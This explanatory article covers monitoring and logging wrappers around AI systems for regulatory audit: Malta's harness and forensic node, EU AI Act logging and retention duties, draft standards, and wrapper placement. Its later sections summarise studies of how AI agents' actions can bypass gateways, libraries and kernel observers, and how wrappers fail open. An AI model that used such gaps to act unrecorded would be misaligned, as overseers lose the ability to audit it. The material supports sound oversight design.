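# Monitoring and logging wrappers around AI systems for regulatory audit

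## What an audit wrapper is and where the idea comes from

An audit wrapper is software around an AI system that records the system's inputs, outputs and changes, and checks them against limits the operator has declared. Its purpose is to let outsiders, usually regulators or auditors, find out afterwards what the system did. Banks, hospitals and public offices use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people. A dispute over such a decision may start months later, after the operator has replaced the model. Without a record from the time, an investigator has only the operator's own account and a system that may now behave differently.

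An event is anything the wrapper records, such as a prediction, a model update or an alarm. The log is the ordered collection of these events. An out-of-bounds event occurs when an input, an output or a sequence of actions falls outside the declared limits, and the wrapper then raises an alarm.

A log is useful as evidence only if it has integrity, completeness and faithfulness. Integrity means that nobody has changed an entry since the wrapper wrote it. Completeness means that every relevant event has an entry. Faithfulness means that each entry matches what happened. A log can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, it may be unaltered but missing 200 refusals, or complete but with the wrong model version on every line.

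### A loan scorer and its limits

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score 10,000 loan applications a day. Building the system starts with records of past loans, which show each borrower's age, income and debts, and whether the borrower repaid. Staff clean these records and put them into a common format. In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the past cases well. Engineers then test the model on loans they kept out of the training. Finally, they deploy it by connecting it to the application form and the bank's decision software, so that it scores every new application.

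The system keeps changing after deployment. Engineers retrain the model on newer loans, correct the code that converts yearly income to monthly income, or change the cut-off score below which the bank refuses an application. The same application can get a different result after such an update. To explain a refusal from last March, an investigator therefore needs a log entry that records which model was running and which cut-off applied, as well as the application and its score.

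The bank has declared four limits. Applicants are between 18 and 75 years old, loans run from €1,000 to €50,000, scores lie between 0 and 1,000, and a person reviews every refusal before it goes out. A program can check the first three by comparing a number with its upper and lower limits. The review rule is harder to check because it connects two events, a score that leads to a refusal and an employee's decision, and the employee probably works in a different program. A wrapper that handles only the model's inputs and outputs cannot check this rule.

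### Debugging logs, filters, documents and audits

Most companies already run software or keep documents that overlap with an audit wrapper. Engineers keep a debugging log to find faults. They record what is convenient for them, change the level of detail, and delete old files when space runs short. These practices are sensible for repairing software, but they make the log unreliable as evidence. A content filter inspects single inputs or outputs and blocks those that break a rule. An audit wrapper may include one, but a filter can work perfectly without keeping any record. If the bank's filter rejects an application for €80,000 without logging it, nobody can later establish how often that happened or whether the filter was running that week.

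Written documentation describes how a company designed a system and expects it to behave. The bank's manual may describe the review rule correctly even if 300 refusals go out without review on a busy Friday. Finding those refusals requires a record of events. In an audit, people gather evidence, compare it with a standard and form an opinion. The wrapper only supplies part of the evidence.

### Hashes and signatures

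Hashes are commonly used to make logs trustworthy. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The widely used function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same data always give the same hash, but changing one digit of a loan amount gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, there is no practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as the first. Suppose the bank sends the regulator the hash of Monday's log on Monday evening. A year later, the regulator can ask for the log, recompute its hash and compare the two, without having stored the log itself. The check works because the regulator holds the old hash. Someone who could rewrite both the log and the only copy of its hash could alter an entry undetected.

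A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key *sk* secret and publishes a matching public key *pk*. To sign an entry *m* with hash H(*m*), the signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that entry. *Court Admissible Forensic Evidence Recording System* (Klimont, 2024) combines signatures with a hash chain to record inspections. Each measuring device signs its data with a private key on a small hardware token, and each entry includes the hash of the one before it, which protects the data against later changes. When the inspection ends, the system overwrites the private keys so that nobody can add entries afterwards.

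Neither technique shows whether an entry is true. If the bank signs an entry marking a refusal "reviewed by a person" when nobody reviewed it, the signature is still valid.

### The Maltese certification scheme

Malta was the first country where a national authority worked these ideas into a scheme for AI. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) had offered certification for blockchain systems since 2018. On 3 October 2019 it published drafts that extended certification to AI, and its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) announced "the world's first national AI certification programme". In *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) also describe the scheme as, to their knowledge, the first of its kind that a national authority with legal powers had put into effect. Ellul chaired the MDIA and McCarthy was its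 first chief executive, so both claims to be first come from the scheme's makers.

Certification was voluntary unless another regulator required it for its own sector. The financial regulator had already required the authority's audits for cryptocurrency businesses, and the health authority had required them for Malta's COVID-19 tracing app. Ellul and colleagues defended this arrangement using the example of credit scoring. Lenders discriminated long before they had software, and the US Congress responded in 1974 with a law that covers lending whatever tool the lender uses. On this view, rules should apply to the activity, and a technology regulator should offer technical checks that other regulators can use.

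An applicant first wrote a Blueprint, a document describing the system. MDIA wanted it to cover the system's purpose, data sources, training set size, algorithms, accuracy where the applicant could compute it, limitations and "failure modes", meaning how the system reacts to unexpected inputs. The Blueprint also had to disclose the system's operating boundaries. The bank would list its four limits there and explain that if, for example, a 79-year-old applied, the system would give no score and pass the case to an employee. An independent systems auditor then compared the code with the Blueprint. If the English description and the code conflicted, the English description prevailed in law, so a bank whose code scored 17-year-olds could not argue that the code was the real specification.

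The harness checked inputs and outputs against the declared boundaries while the system ran. MDIA's *AI-ITA Nomenclature* (2019), where ITA stands for the Maltese legal term "innovative technology arrangement", describes it as a safeguard that triggers the declared failure mode whenever something falls outside the expected range. The harness had to send its decisions to a separate store, the forensic node, unless the applicant gave a valid reason not to. An applicant could leave the harness out if the Blueprint explained why, described the risks and set out other measures.

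MDIA divided an AI system into data collection, data processing, the AI engine and the application that people use, and drew the harness alongside all four. The obligations were much weaker at the early stages. During data collection, the harness "may" protect the data from unauthorised access or modification, and the node "may" log who accessed the data set and what they did to it. During processing, the harness may check automated steps for unexpected behaviour. As the data enter the AI engine, they may be checked further for pollution, bias and anomalies. So if the bank's staff removed 5,000 defaulted loans before training, these provisions did not require the bank to log the removal.

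Other parts of the scheme applied to those stages. MDIA's *AI-ITA Systems Audit Control Objectives* (2019), the list auditors worked from, included documenting the source, quality and retention of data, and authorising any changes to data outside routine processing. The authority also treated a change to a training set as material if an auditor had already assessed that set. Malta therefore relied mainly on paperwork and periodic audits before deployment, and made recording compulsory chiefly for the running system.

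The last safeguard was the Technical Administrator, a person or firm that the applicant had to keep in office at all times. The law required built-in features that let the administrator intervene if the system caused a user material loss or materially broke the law. Ellul and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps learning after deployment and begins to discriminate. The administrator must be able to halt it and restore an older model, which requires the operator to have kept regular snapshots.

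### Why the harness and the forensic node had to be separate

The forensic node stored information on runtime behaviour in real time: inputs, outputs and, where applicable, data that could help explain how the system got from one to the other. Ellul and colleagues insist that the node be separate from the harness because the node logs data, while the harness monitors boundaries.

If 40 of the 10,000 applications the bank handles in a day fall outside the limits, the harness intervenes 40 times, while the node stores all 10,000. If an applicant complains about a score of 430, which is well inside the permitted range, a record of only the harness's interventions would have no entry for that application.

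Another reason to keep the node separate from the harness, which Ellul and colleagues do not give, is that the harness can itself be wrong. Suppose a programmer types the upper age limit as 57 instead of 75. The harness now turns away applicants aged 60 and treats each alarm as correct. If the only record is the harness's own list of alarms, without ages, the mistake looks like a run of unsuitable applicants. An auditor can repeat the comparison and find the error in minutes if the node holds both the ages and the harness's decisions. A separate node can also keep recording when the harness crashes, as long as the data reach it by another route.

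Separating the two components did not make the node independent of the company. The applicant had to set up the node, and the Technical Administrator with access to it could be the applicant's own employee.

### What the forensic node had to guarantee

The authority issued a separate guideline on the node, which the law firm GTG summarised in Mondaq's *Malta Digital Innovation Authority Sets Out Purpose And Requirements Of Forensic Node* (2020). The guideline grew out of the blockchain scheme and still refers to blockchain transactions, but it did not require the node to be on a blockchain, because the contents could be sensitive. The node had to be in a data centre in Malta, and the Technical Administrator had to have access at all times, including the keys to any encrypted data. The audit objectives also required the node to be available around the clock and national authorities to be able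 to get access on request.

The guideline made three demands on the record, and they match the properties of a good log quite closely.

| Demand on the forensic node | Property | What it means for the loan scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Record all relevant events in real time, without risk of omission or corruption | Completeness | 10,000 applications on Monday leave 10,000 input entries, and every refusal has its review entry |
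| Store the information so that nobody can change or remove it | Integrity | Monday's entries read the same a year later |
| Give the Technical Administrator timely access | Access | The administrator can produce one applicant's entries when an authority asks for them |

All three demands use the word "faithful" or "faithfully", but with two different meanings. The storage demand requires information to stay faithful to what the node originally recorded, which is integrity. The recording and access demands require the record to be faithful to the original events. This is faithfulness in the strict sense, and tamper-proof storage does not ensure it. If the node receives a score of 640 while the bank's decision software acts on 460, the node will preserve the wrong number. Recording in real time helps somewhat because it leaves little time to alter the information before it is recorded, but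 it doesn't help if an entry was false from the start.

"Without risk of omission" is also an absolute standard that no real system meets, since a power cut at the wrong moment can lose an entry. MDIA set a lower standard for the audit that tested the node, defining it as a "reasonable assurance engagement", in which an auditor gathers enough evidence for a well-founded opinion but guarantees nothing. An applicant who could not build a node for technical reasons had to explain them and propose another way to store the same information in Malta, in real time and in tamper-proof form.

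### From a voluntary certificate to the EU AI Act

In April 2020, half a year after the Maltese drafts, Miles Brundage and colleagues brought a similar idea to a wider audience in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They observed that AI systems lack traceable logs of the steps taken in problem definition, design, development and operation. They recommended that standards bodies work with academia and industry on audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. Their proposal covered earlier stages of a system's development than the compulsory part of Malta's node, but it was only a recommendation and was not backed by a certificate or an auditor.

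Malta's authority, MDIA, kept its logging requirements after replacing the form in which it first issued them. Its *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* (2023) covers many kinds of digital product, including AI, and grades assessments from level 0, a self-assessment, to level 3, a full systems audit. From level 1 upwards, applicants need a logging mechanism unless the authority grants a written exemption. The requirements are nearly the same as those for the forensic node, except that recording must happen in "near-real-time", access is now for the authority itself, and a Technical Administrator is necessary only if the authority specifically says so. The framework doesn't specify a technique for preventing tampering, so applicants choose one and describe it in their Blueprint.

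It is unclear how many AI systems ever received the 2019 certificate. The authority's current list, MDIA's *Recognitions*, includes the newer framework and a sandbox for testing new technology, but no separate AI certificate and no figures. The documents therefore show how a national authority thought such a system should work, but not how harnesses and forensic nodes performed in use. As a recent example of its recognitions, the authority issued MDIA's *Mark of Credit* (2026) in April to Malta's environment ministry for a pilot called Smart Utilities AI. This is a level 1 recognition, which under the newer framework comes from a sandbox programme and ranks well below certification.

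The authority's main role in AI now comes from European law. According to MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025, Maltese regulations of that year made it the lead national authority for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and the market surveillance authority for all AI systems except those in law enforcement. Micallef Grimaud, Scicluna and Grima (2026) write in *Malta* that it can inspect, demand information and impose fines, and that it coordinates with the financial regulator on AI in finance. On 10 August 2026, the *MDIA Regulatory Complaints Form* still marked the Act's provision on complaints as not yet applicable.

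The Act also departs from Ellul and colleagues' 2021 position that binding rules should follow the activity rather than the technology. It places duties on AI systems themselves, graded by the risk of their use. Micallef Grimaud and colleagues note that creditworthiness assessment falls in the high-risk class, for which the Act requires logging, so the bank's loan scorer must have logging whether or not the bank wants a certificate.

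## Which events the law requires to be recorded

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires a loan-scoring system to have logging but does not list the events such a system must log. Article 12 sets out three purposes for logging, and the company that builds the system has to work out which events serve them. The scope of this duty depends mainly on the terms "event" and "traceability", which the Act does not define.

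### What counts as an event

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard of May 2026 from the European Committee for Standardization, defines an event as a change of state of any type, or a change in a particular set of circumstances. New scores, model updates and drops in accuracy are all events. A note to the definition also includes expected changes that do not occur. The bank needs this note for its review rule, because when a refusal goes out that no employee has looked at, the event is the missing review. No program sends a signal when a review doesn't happen, so the wrapper can record the omission only if it is programmed to identify when a review is due and to check for one before the letter goes out.

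On its own, the definition is too broad for a logging rule, because the server that runs the loan scorer changes state billions of times a second. Article 12 narrows it by requiring a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". In CEN's draft, traceability under Article 12 means that someone can use the automatic logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version its provider put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition of traceability does not require the logs to explain why an applicant scored 430.

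The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). A provider's description of its system therefore affects how much it must log. A scoring system that decides on loans needs more detailed records than one that sorts applications for staff to decide. The bank might prefer the more modest description, but a brochure promising instant decisions would count against that description.

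### Article 12 clause by clause

The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 12* states that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The system must be able to make the record itself, so notes that an employee types up afterwards do not satisfy the requirement, and a provider cannot remove logging after a pilot phase. The paragraph requires only this capability. The obligation to switch the recording on comes indirectly from Article 26, which requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system's operation. A bank that builds its own scorer and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

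The second paragraph contains the three purposes. Logging must enable the recording of events relevant for:

- identifying situations that may lead to the system presenting a risk, or to a substantial modification;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it goes on the market;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

"Risk" here is a term from product-safety law, meaning a potential for harm to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended purpose. In lending, the most likely example is discrimination. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check of a system against the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Extending the scorer from consumer loans to mortgages would qualify, but a quarterly retraining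 that the bank described in its assessment probably would not. The log still has to include the retraining, because nobody can identify the substantial changes without a record of every change.

The provider's monitoring covers performance in use. For the bank, that means comparing scores with repayments, which arrive a year or more later, so each log entry needs an identifier that connects it to the eventual loan. Deployers must also monitor the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer with reason to think that the system may present a risk must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. The Act treats a bank's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the bank complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law. This exception doesn't change Article 12, so the scorer must still be able to produce the log.

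The third paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, for example cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. Here the Act does list a minimum:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the results.

If a camera at a station compares 50,000 faces in a day and reports 12 matches, the legal minimum is to log the input data for those 12. If the system fails to recognise a wanted person, it does not have to log that person's image. TheAI system's "each use" also needs interpretation, since a camera that runs all day could count as one use or as 50,000. CEN's draft settles this by defining operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and performing identification.

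### How long logs last and who can see them

Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) places nearly the same duty on deployers. Both duties cover only logs under that party's control. Each party must keep them for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

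The bank receives about 1.8 million applications in six months. The six-month minimum is short for lending. If the bank refuses an applicant on 1 March and deletes the entry in September, the record is gone when the applicant complains in October. The law's reference to intended purpose supports a longer period, because loans run for years and an applicant may learn only much later that the system treated similar people differently. CEN's draft partly addresses this by requiring that, where a system could cause irreversible harm, logs be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

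Both articles require financial institutions subject to governance rules in EU financial services law to keep the logs as part of the documentation they hold under that law. The Act sets no separate retention period for these logs. The most natural reading is that any retention period in financial law applies, and that the six-month minimum applies otherwise.

*Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, on ai-act-law.eu, requires a provider to give an authority access to logs upon a reasoned request, but only to logs under the provider's control. For deployers, Article 26(12) imposes a general duty to cooperate without mentioning logs. The difference matters little to a bank that is both provider and deployer, but it could matter if the bank rents the scorer from a vendor and holds the logs itself. Under *article 74*, paragraph 6, the authority for a bank's high-risk AI is by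 default the national authority responsible for regulated financial institutions, normally the financial supervisor.

### When the duties begin

These requirements do not bind the bank yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the application of Articles 12, 19 and 26 without changing their wording. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These uses include loan scoring, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview names as high-risk. For AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices, the articles apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of standards and national authorities, which would have made compliance significantly more expensive.

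Systems already in service when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. So if the bank launched its scorer in 2025 and leaves the design alone, it will have no logging duty under the Act in December 2027. The exemption is hard to apply to retrained models, because the regulation does not settle whether changing a model's internal numbers, but not the rest of the program, counts as a design change. A bank that relies on the exemption also has to show that nothing significant changed, which requires a record of its updates.

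Two other amendments affect what providers will log. The first removes the Commission's power to prescribe a template for monitoring plans and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Each provider therefore has more freedom to decide what it monitors and which events it needs to log for that purpose. The second lets the Commission limit several requirements for Annex I products, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

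### Two draft standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn the three purposes into engineering requirements. A company may comply without them, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a product built to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Two drafts deal with logging. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical specification, and CEN's draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. CEN's draft therefore lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents whose content forms part of its own requirements.

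Under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the November draft of the international standard, the provider decides, based on risk, which events the system detects, which of them are relevant, and which relevant events it logs. The provider has to explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. The draft groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operation includes software errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring includes attacks, unwanted bias and model drift (a gradual change in how well the model fits current cases). An entry can consist of a timestamp, the component that produced it, an event code, the data and a severity level.

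VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, also covers the clause on what logs must contain. Most of the items it lists concern errors (error codes, severity, retry attempts, fallback and recovery) and help an engineer repair a fault. Many disputes about loans will concern scores that the system computed without error, and for those the list includes only general context such as timestamps and component identifiers.

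CEN's draft is closer to the structure of Article 12. It has separate clauses for events that point to hazards, events that may indicate a substantial modification, events for the provider's monitoring, and events for the deployer's monitoring. It also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. The word "integrity" can mislead, because CEN defines it as accuracy and completeness together, whereas the integrity that a hash protects is only the absence of later changes.

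Neither standard appears to have been published by early December 2026. In June, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final draft stage and prEN 18229-1 at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. The German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still offers only the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970. For prEN 18229-1, the Serbian institute's entry, ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), gives 27 July 2026 as the end of the enquiry, and the catalogue entry for CEN's draft forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. That would leave the bank six months before the duties begin. However, CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, agreed to let delayed AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They then hold comments from the enquiry for the next version, so a standard published this way may have known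 defects. In the meantime, companies have non-binding guidance such as the *12 records guide* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

### The bank's list

The bank can draw up a list from the three purposes and the two drafts. The last column marks entries on which two competent readers could disagree.

| Event | Purpose it serves | Room for disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version goes live | Substantial modification | No |
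| A 79-year-old applies and the system passes the case to an employee | Risk, deployer's monitoring | No |
| The scorer crashes, or returns a score of 1,040 | Risk, deployer's monitoring | No |
| The system scores an application within all limits | Both kinds of monitoring | Yes: one entry per application, or daily totals? |
| Staff raise the cut-off from 500 to 520 | Risk, substantial modification | Yes: is the cut-off part of the AI system? |
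| An employee confirms or overturns a refusal | Deployer's monitoring | Yes: this happens in another program |
| A refusal goes out without review | Risk | Yes: also in another program, and the event is an absence |
| The approval rate for applicants under 25 falls from 60% to 45% in four months | Risk, provider's monitoring | Yes: at what point does a trend become an event? |
| Engineers train a new model and discard it | Substantial modification | Yes: does the system's lifetime include versions that never ran? |
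| A borrower defaults two years after approval | Provider's monitoring | Yes: the default appears in the loan accounts |

Ordinary scores are the largest item in the log, and Article 12 can be read as requiring either a record of each score or only daily totals. The article requires only relevant events, and daily totals by age and income are arguably enough to reveal discrimination or falling accuracy. But totals don't show whether 200 applications went through last month's model on one afternoon. Recording each score fits CEN's definition of traceability better, because that definition depends on verifying which version was running. The argument for this stricter reading would be stronger if the final standard keeps the definition.

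Whether the cut-off is part of the AI system depends on how the bank's own documentation describes that system. If it describes a system that produces decisions, the cut-off is part of the system, but if it describes one that produces scores, the cut-off belongs to the decision software that uses them. The effect on applicants is the same in both cases. If 300 people a day score between 500 and 519, raising the cut-off from 500 to 520 means that the bank refuses 300 more people a day, even though the model is unchanged.

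A trend is also difficult, because approvals for young applicants fall a little each week and no single week stands out. In practice, the event is the moment when a monitoring program finds that the fall has passed a threshold chosen by the bank. The bank logs an event during the four months if the threshold is 10 percentage points, but not if it is 20.

### Laws that list their events

Other laws avoid these disputes by naming the events. UN Regulation No. 157 governs cars that keep their lane and speed without the driver's input. Each car must carry a recorder that logs a fixed set of events, including the system switching on or off, a demand that the driver take over, the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a severe failure. The recorder stores the date, time and software version with each event. The list is short because it mainly serves to establish whether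 the driver or the system was in control. It does not include camera images, so after a crash with a cyclist, the record can show that the system was driving but not whether it detected the cyclist.

EU financial law has a comparable rule for trading software. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, a firm that uses high-frequency trading algorithms must record the details of every order immediately on submission, in a prescribed format, so it doesn't have to judge which orders are relevant. The details include a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. The firm must keep the records for five years, ten times the Act's minimum.

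With a list of required events, programmers know what to build, firms produce records that a supervisor can compare, and an inspector can notice a gap without understanding the system. For example, if a car's recorder has two activations with no deactivation between them, a record is missing. But a list covers only the questions its drafters foresaw, so a manufacturer can comply fully and still lack the record that an investigation needs, as with the cyclist.

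The argument for defining the required records by purpose is that the Act covers systems with few events in common, such as loan scorers, exam graders, CV-sorting software and surgical robots. A single list of events would be either very long or nearly empty. ISO/IEC's draft adds that developers often cannot know what is important to log until a system is running, and that the relevance of an event can change later. For example, if a comparison website begins sending the bank applications with incomes in the wrong currency, under a purpose-based rule the bank should start recording where each application came from, without waiting for a change in the regulation.

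That flexibility makes the law harder to enforce. The company decides which events are relevant, although it has an interest in not recording those that may later count against it, and the supervisor has to contest that decision after the events have gone unrecorded. Requiring the company to justify its criteria in writing helps, because it gives the supervisor something to challenge before a dispute arises, but it does not make every bank record the same fields. Critics also object that Article 12 names no records that would settle a claim.

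Article 12 already combines the two approaches for biometric identification by adding a fixed minimum to the general purposes. Loan scoring is uniform enough for the same treatment. Requiring the model version, cut-off, score and review to be recorded for every application would remove several of the disagreements in the bank's list, and the general purposes would still cover events that nobody foresaw. Such a minimum could go in the guidelines that Article 96, as amended in 2026, obliges the Commission to issue on applying Articles 8 to 15 and Articles 25 and 26, with particular attention to the sectors most likely to be affected by the Act.

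## Where the wrapper sits and what can bypass it

A wrapper cannot record an event that never reaches it, even if the event is on its list of events to log. Coverage is the share of relevant events that pass through a point where the wrapper records them. If the bank's model produces 10,040 scores in a day and 10,000 of them pass through that point, coverage is 10,000/10,040, or about 99.6%. Completeness requires more than coverage, because a wrapper can also lose an event after receiving it, for example when its database crashes. Preventing bypasses depends mainly on where the wrapper sits, and preventing losses depends on the order in which it performs its steps.

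### The reference monitor

Computer security has long had the idea of a checkpoint that nothing can bypass, which *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) called a reference monitor. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and feared that one of them would write a program to read files above their clearance. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a user's program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to resist tampering, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. It has to be small because nobody can confirm that it meets the other two requirements without examining all of it.

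Anderson used the HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, to show how a design fails. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction suspended. Treating the operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely.

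An audit wrapper needs the same properties even if it only records and never blocks anything. The log has gaps if staff can reach the model by another route or switch the wrapper off. If the wrapper is too large for an auditor to examine, the auditor has to trust the bank's description of it.

### Four placements

Much of the recent evidence on where to place a wrapper comes from AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as running a command or sending a file. An agent harness is the program that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls, or requests to use other software. Agents are hard to monitor fully because they can act by many routes, so a loan scorer, which does one thing, may be easier to monitor than these results suggest.

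The bank's developers add **a library inside the application** that writes an entry whenever the decision software requests a score. The library can read whatever the application holds in memory, including the converted income and the cut-off, but it records only the calls that developers route through it. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that application traces can miss the actions of generated scripts, separate programs and child processes that were not set up for recording. A developer can also remove the library in the next release or forget to call it in a new function.

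A gateway is a server that receives each request, forwards it to the model and returns the answer. One gateway can serve the bank's website, branches and call centre without changes to the model. It records what crosses the network, but not what the decision software later does with the score. The infrastructure team or a vendor usually runs the gateway, so the model's developers cannot quietly change it.

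A gateway can check only the requests that pass through it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect and identified which ones each wrapper placement can check. A plain gateway could reliably check only one, tool calls sent over the web to a remote server. Blocking all other outgoing network traffic stops direct connections, but the agent can still write files or start programs on its own machine.

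**A separate process beside the application** runs on the same machine and receives events from it. The process can keep running if the application crashes, and if it has its own permissions, it can prevent the application from rewriting entries. But it depends on the application to send each event in a form it can read. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested one set of rules through a library, two kinds of gateway and a local helper program that a coding agent calls before each action. All four gave the same results wherever they could handle the same case, with one exception. The helper could not process whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, and stopped without consulting the rules. Depending on the settings, the agent's action was then either refused without a record or allowed, with only an increase in a counter of missing evidence. In the bank's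 system, a similar fault would hide an absurdly large loan amount, which is an out-of-bounds event the wrapper is meant to record.

Whoever administers the machine controls the wrapper, even when it runs as a separate process. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a small recording and approval layer for agents on personal computers, and does not claim that the layer fully defends against malicious users with administrative access.

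**An observer in the operating system** can record which files any program on the machine opens, which processes start and which network connections they make. On Linux, such observers often use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. The observer can record an employee starting a second copy of the scorer on the server, but file paths and network addresses do not show that the bank refused an applicant. *AgentSight* (2025) narrows this gap by also using eBPF to read the model's encrypted traffic. The bank's system administrators control the observer.

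Toyoda and colleagues calculated that an observer in the kernel could check 13 of the 15 routes. But the product they installed there checked only seven of the 15 actions in a test. It missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls, because it covered only some kinds of system activity. The test used only four of the 15 routes, so the figures for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs.

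| Placement | Runs on every access? | Resists tampering? | Small enough to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Only on calls routed through it | Poorly: it shares the application's memory and code | The library may be, but the application around it usually isn't |
| Gateway | Only if the network blocks every other route to the model | Against the application's developers, but not its own operators | Depends on how many functions the gateway has |
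| Separate process | Only on events the application hands over | Against the application, but not the machine's administrator | Often |
| Operating-system observer | On most activity of that machine, if the observer covers it | Against ordinary programs, but not the administrator | The observer may be, but the kernel beneath it is not |

None of the four meets all three requirements on its own. Combining them helps only if they cover different routes. Toyoda and colleagues identified five routes that bypass every placement above the kernel, so adding a gateway to an agent harness's own checks gives more detail about the same actions but covers none of these five. An application-level record and a kernel observer complement each other better, because the record captures the meaning of an action and the observer detects activity that the application never reported.

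Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a more elaborate combination. One component, the "reasoning plane", decides whether an agent may act, and can intervene at seven points between planning and recording. Four existing layers of a company's systems (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the decision and report whether they succeeded. The reports go into one record, so an auditor does not have to match four separate logs. Tallam argues for the design's guarantees without proving them formally, and has measured only the core of the decision component.

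Closing the other routes is a more direct way to improve coverage. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that a checkpoint covers everything an agent does only if isolation leaves the agent no other way to act. Operators can easily overestimate how complete this isolation is. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system for agents, claimed that the system's checks covered all 123 paths. The paper withdrew that claim after a recount on the running system found 59 paths, of which 43 passed through a check.

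### When the wrapper cannot write

Suppose the bank's gateway receives every request, but the disk that holds the log is full. A fail-open wrapper releases the score anyway, and the decision takes effect without a log entry. A fail-closed wrapper withholds the score until it can write the entry.

Failing closed works only if the wrapper knows when an entry is safe. When a program writes to a file, the operating system normally keeps the data in memory first and copies them to disk a little later. A power cut in between destroys the entry. The wrapper therefore has to ask for the copy to disk and wait for confirmation, which makes the safe order:

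1. Decide: the model returns 430 and the software prepares a refusal.
2. Write: the wrapper sends the entry to storage.
3. Confirm: the storage reports that the entry is on disk.
4. Release: the wrapper passes the refusal on.

A crash before step 3 may destroy the entry, but nobody has received the refusal yet, so the bank can score the application again. A crash between steps 3 and 4 leaves an entry for a refusal that was never sent. This order can therefore produce surplus entries but no unrecorded refusals, provided the storage's reports are accurate. If the wrapper releases the refusal before step 3, a crash can leave the bank with no record of a refusal the applicant has received. Beshane (2026) concludes more generally in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that no system can both guarantee that a record survives a crash and answer before its storage has secured the record.

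### Three experiments from 2026

Beshane built a prototype that sends the caller a signed receipt for each decision. The receipt has a field that reads "durable=true" only if the disk confirmed the log entry. A customer who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching entry from the operator. If a write fails, the prototype stops.

On one computer with four parallel workers, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds, when it did not wait for the disk. When it waited for each entry to reach the disk, it handled about 242 a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Adding workers did not increase the rate, because the prototype writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. The benchmark measured speed and recovery time, but not how many records a crash destroys.

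*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) measured whether a logging system loses records when faults occur. The system, which Shaw also built, decides whether an agent's tool call may run and commits the decision to a database before answering. If it cannot commit, it returns an error. Shaw sent it 30 requests a second in 75-second runs and, from second 20 to second 40, injected one of 13 faults, such as killing the database, freezing it, cutting its network connection or filling its storage. To test a crash of the decision service itself, Shaw killed the service three times during the run. Each fault and a fault-free control were run five times, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. A program outside the system compared the answers clients received with the log.

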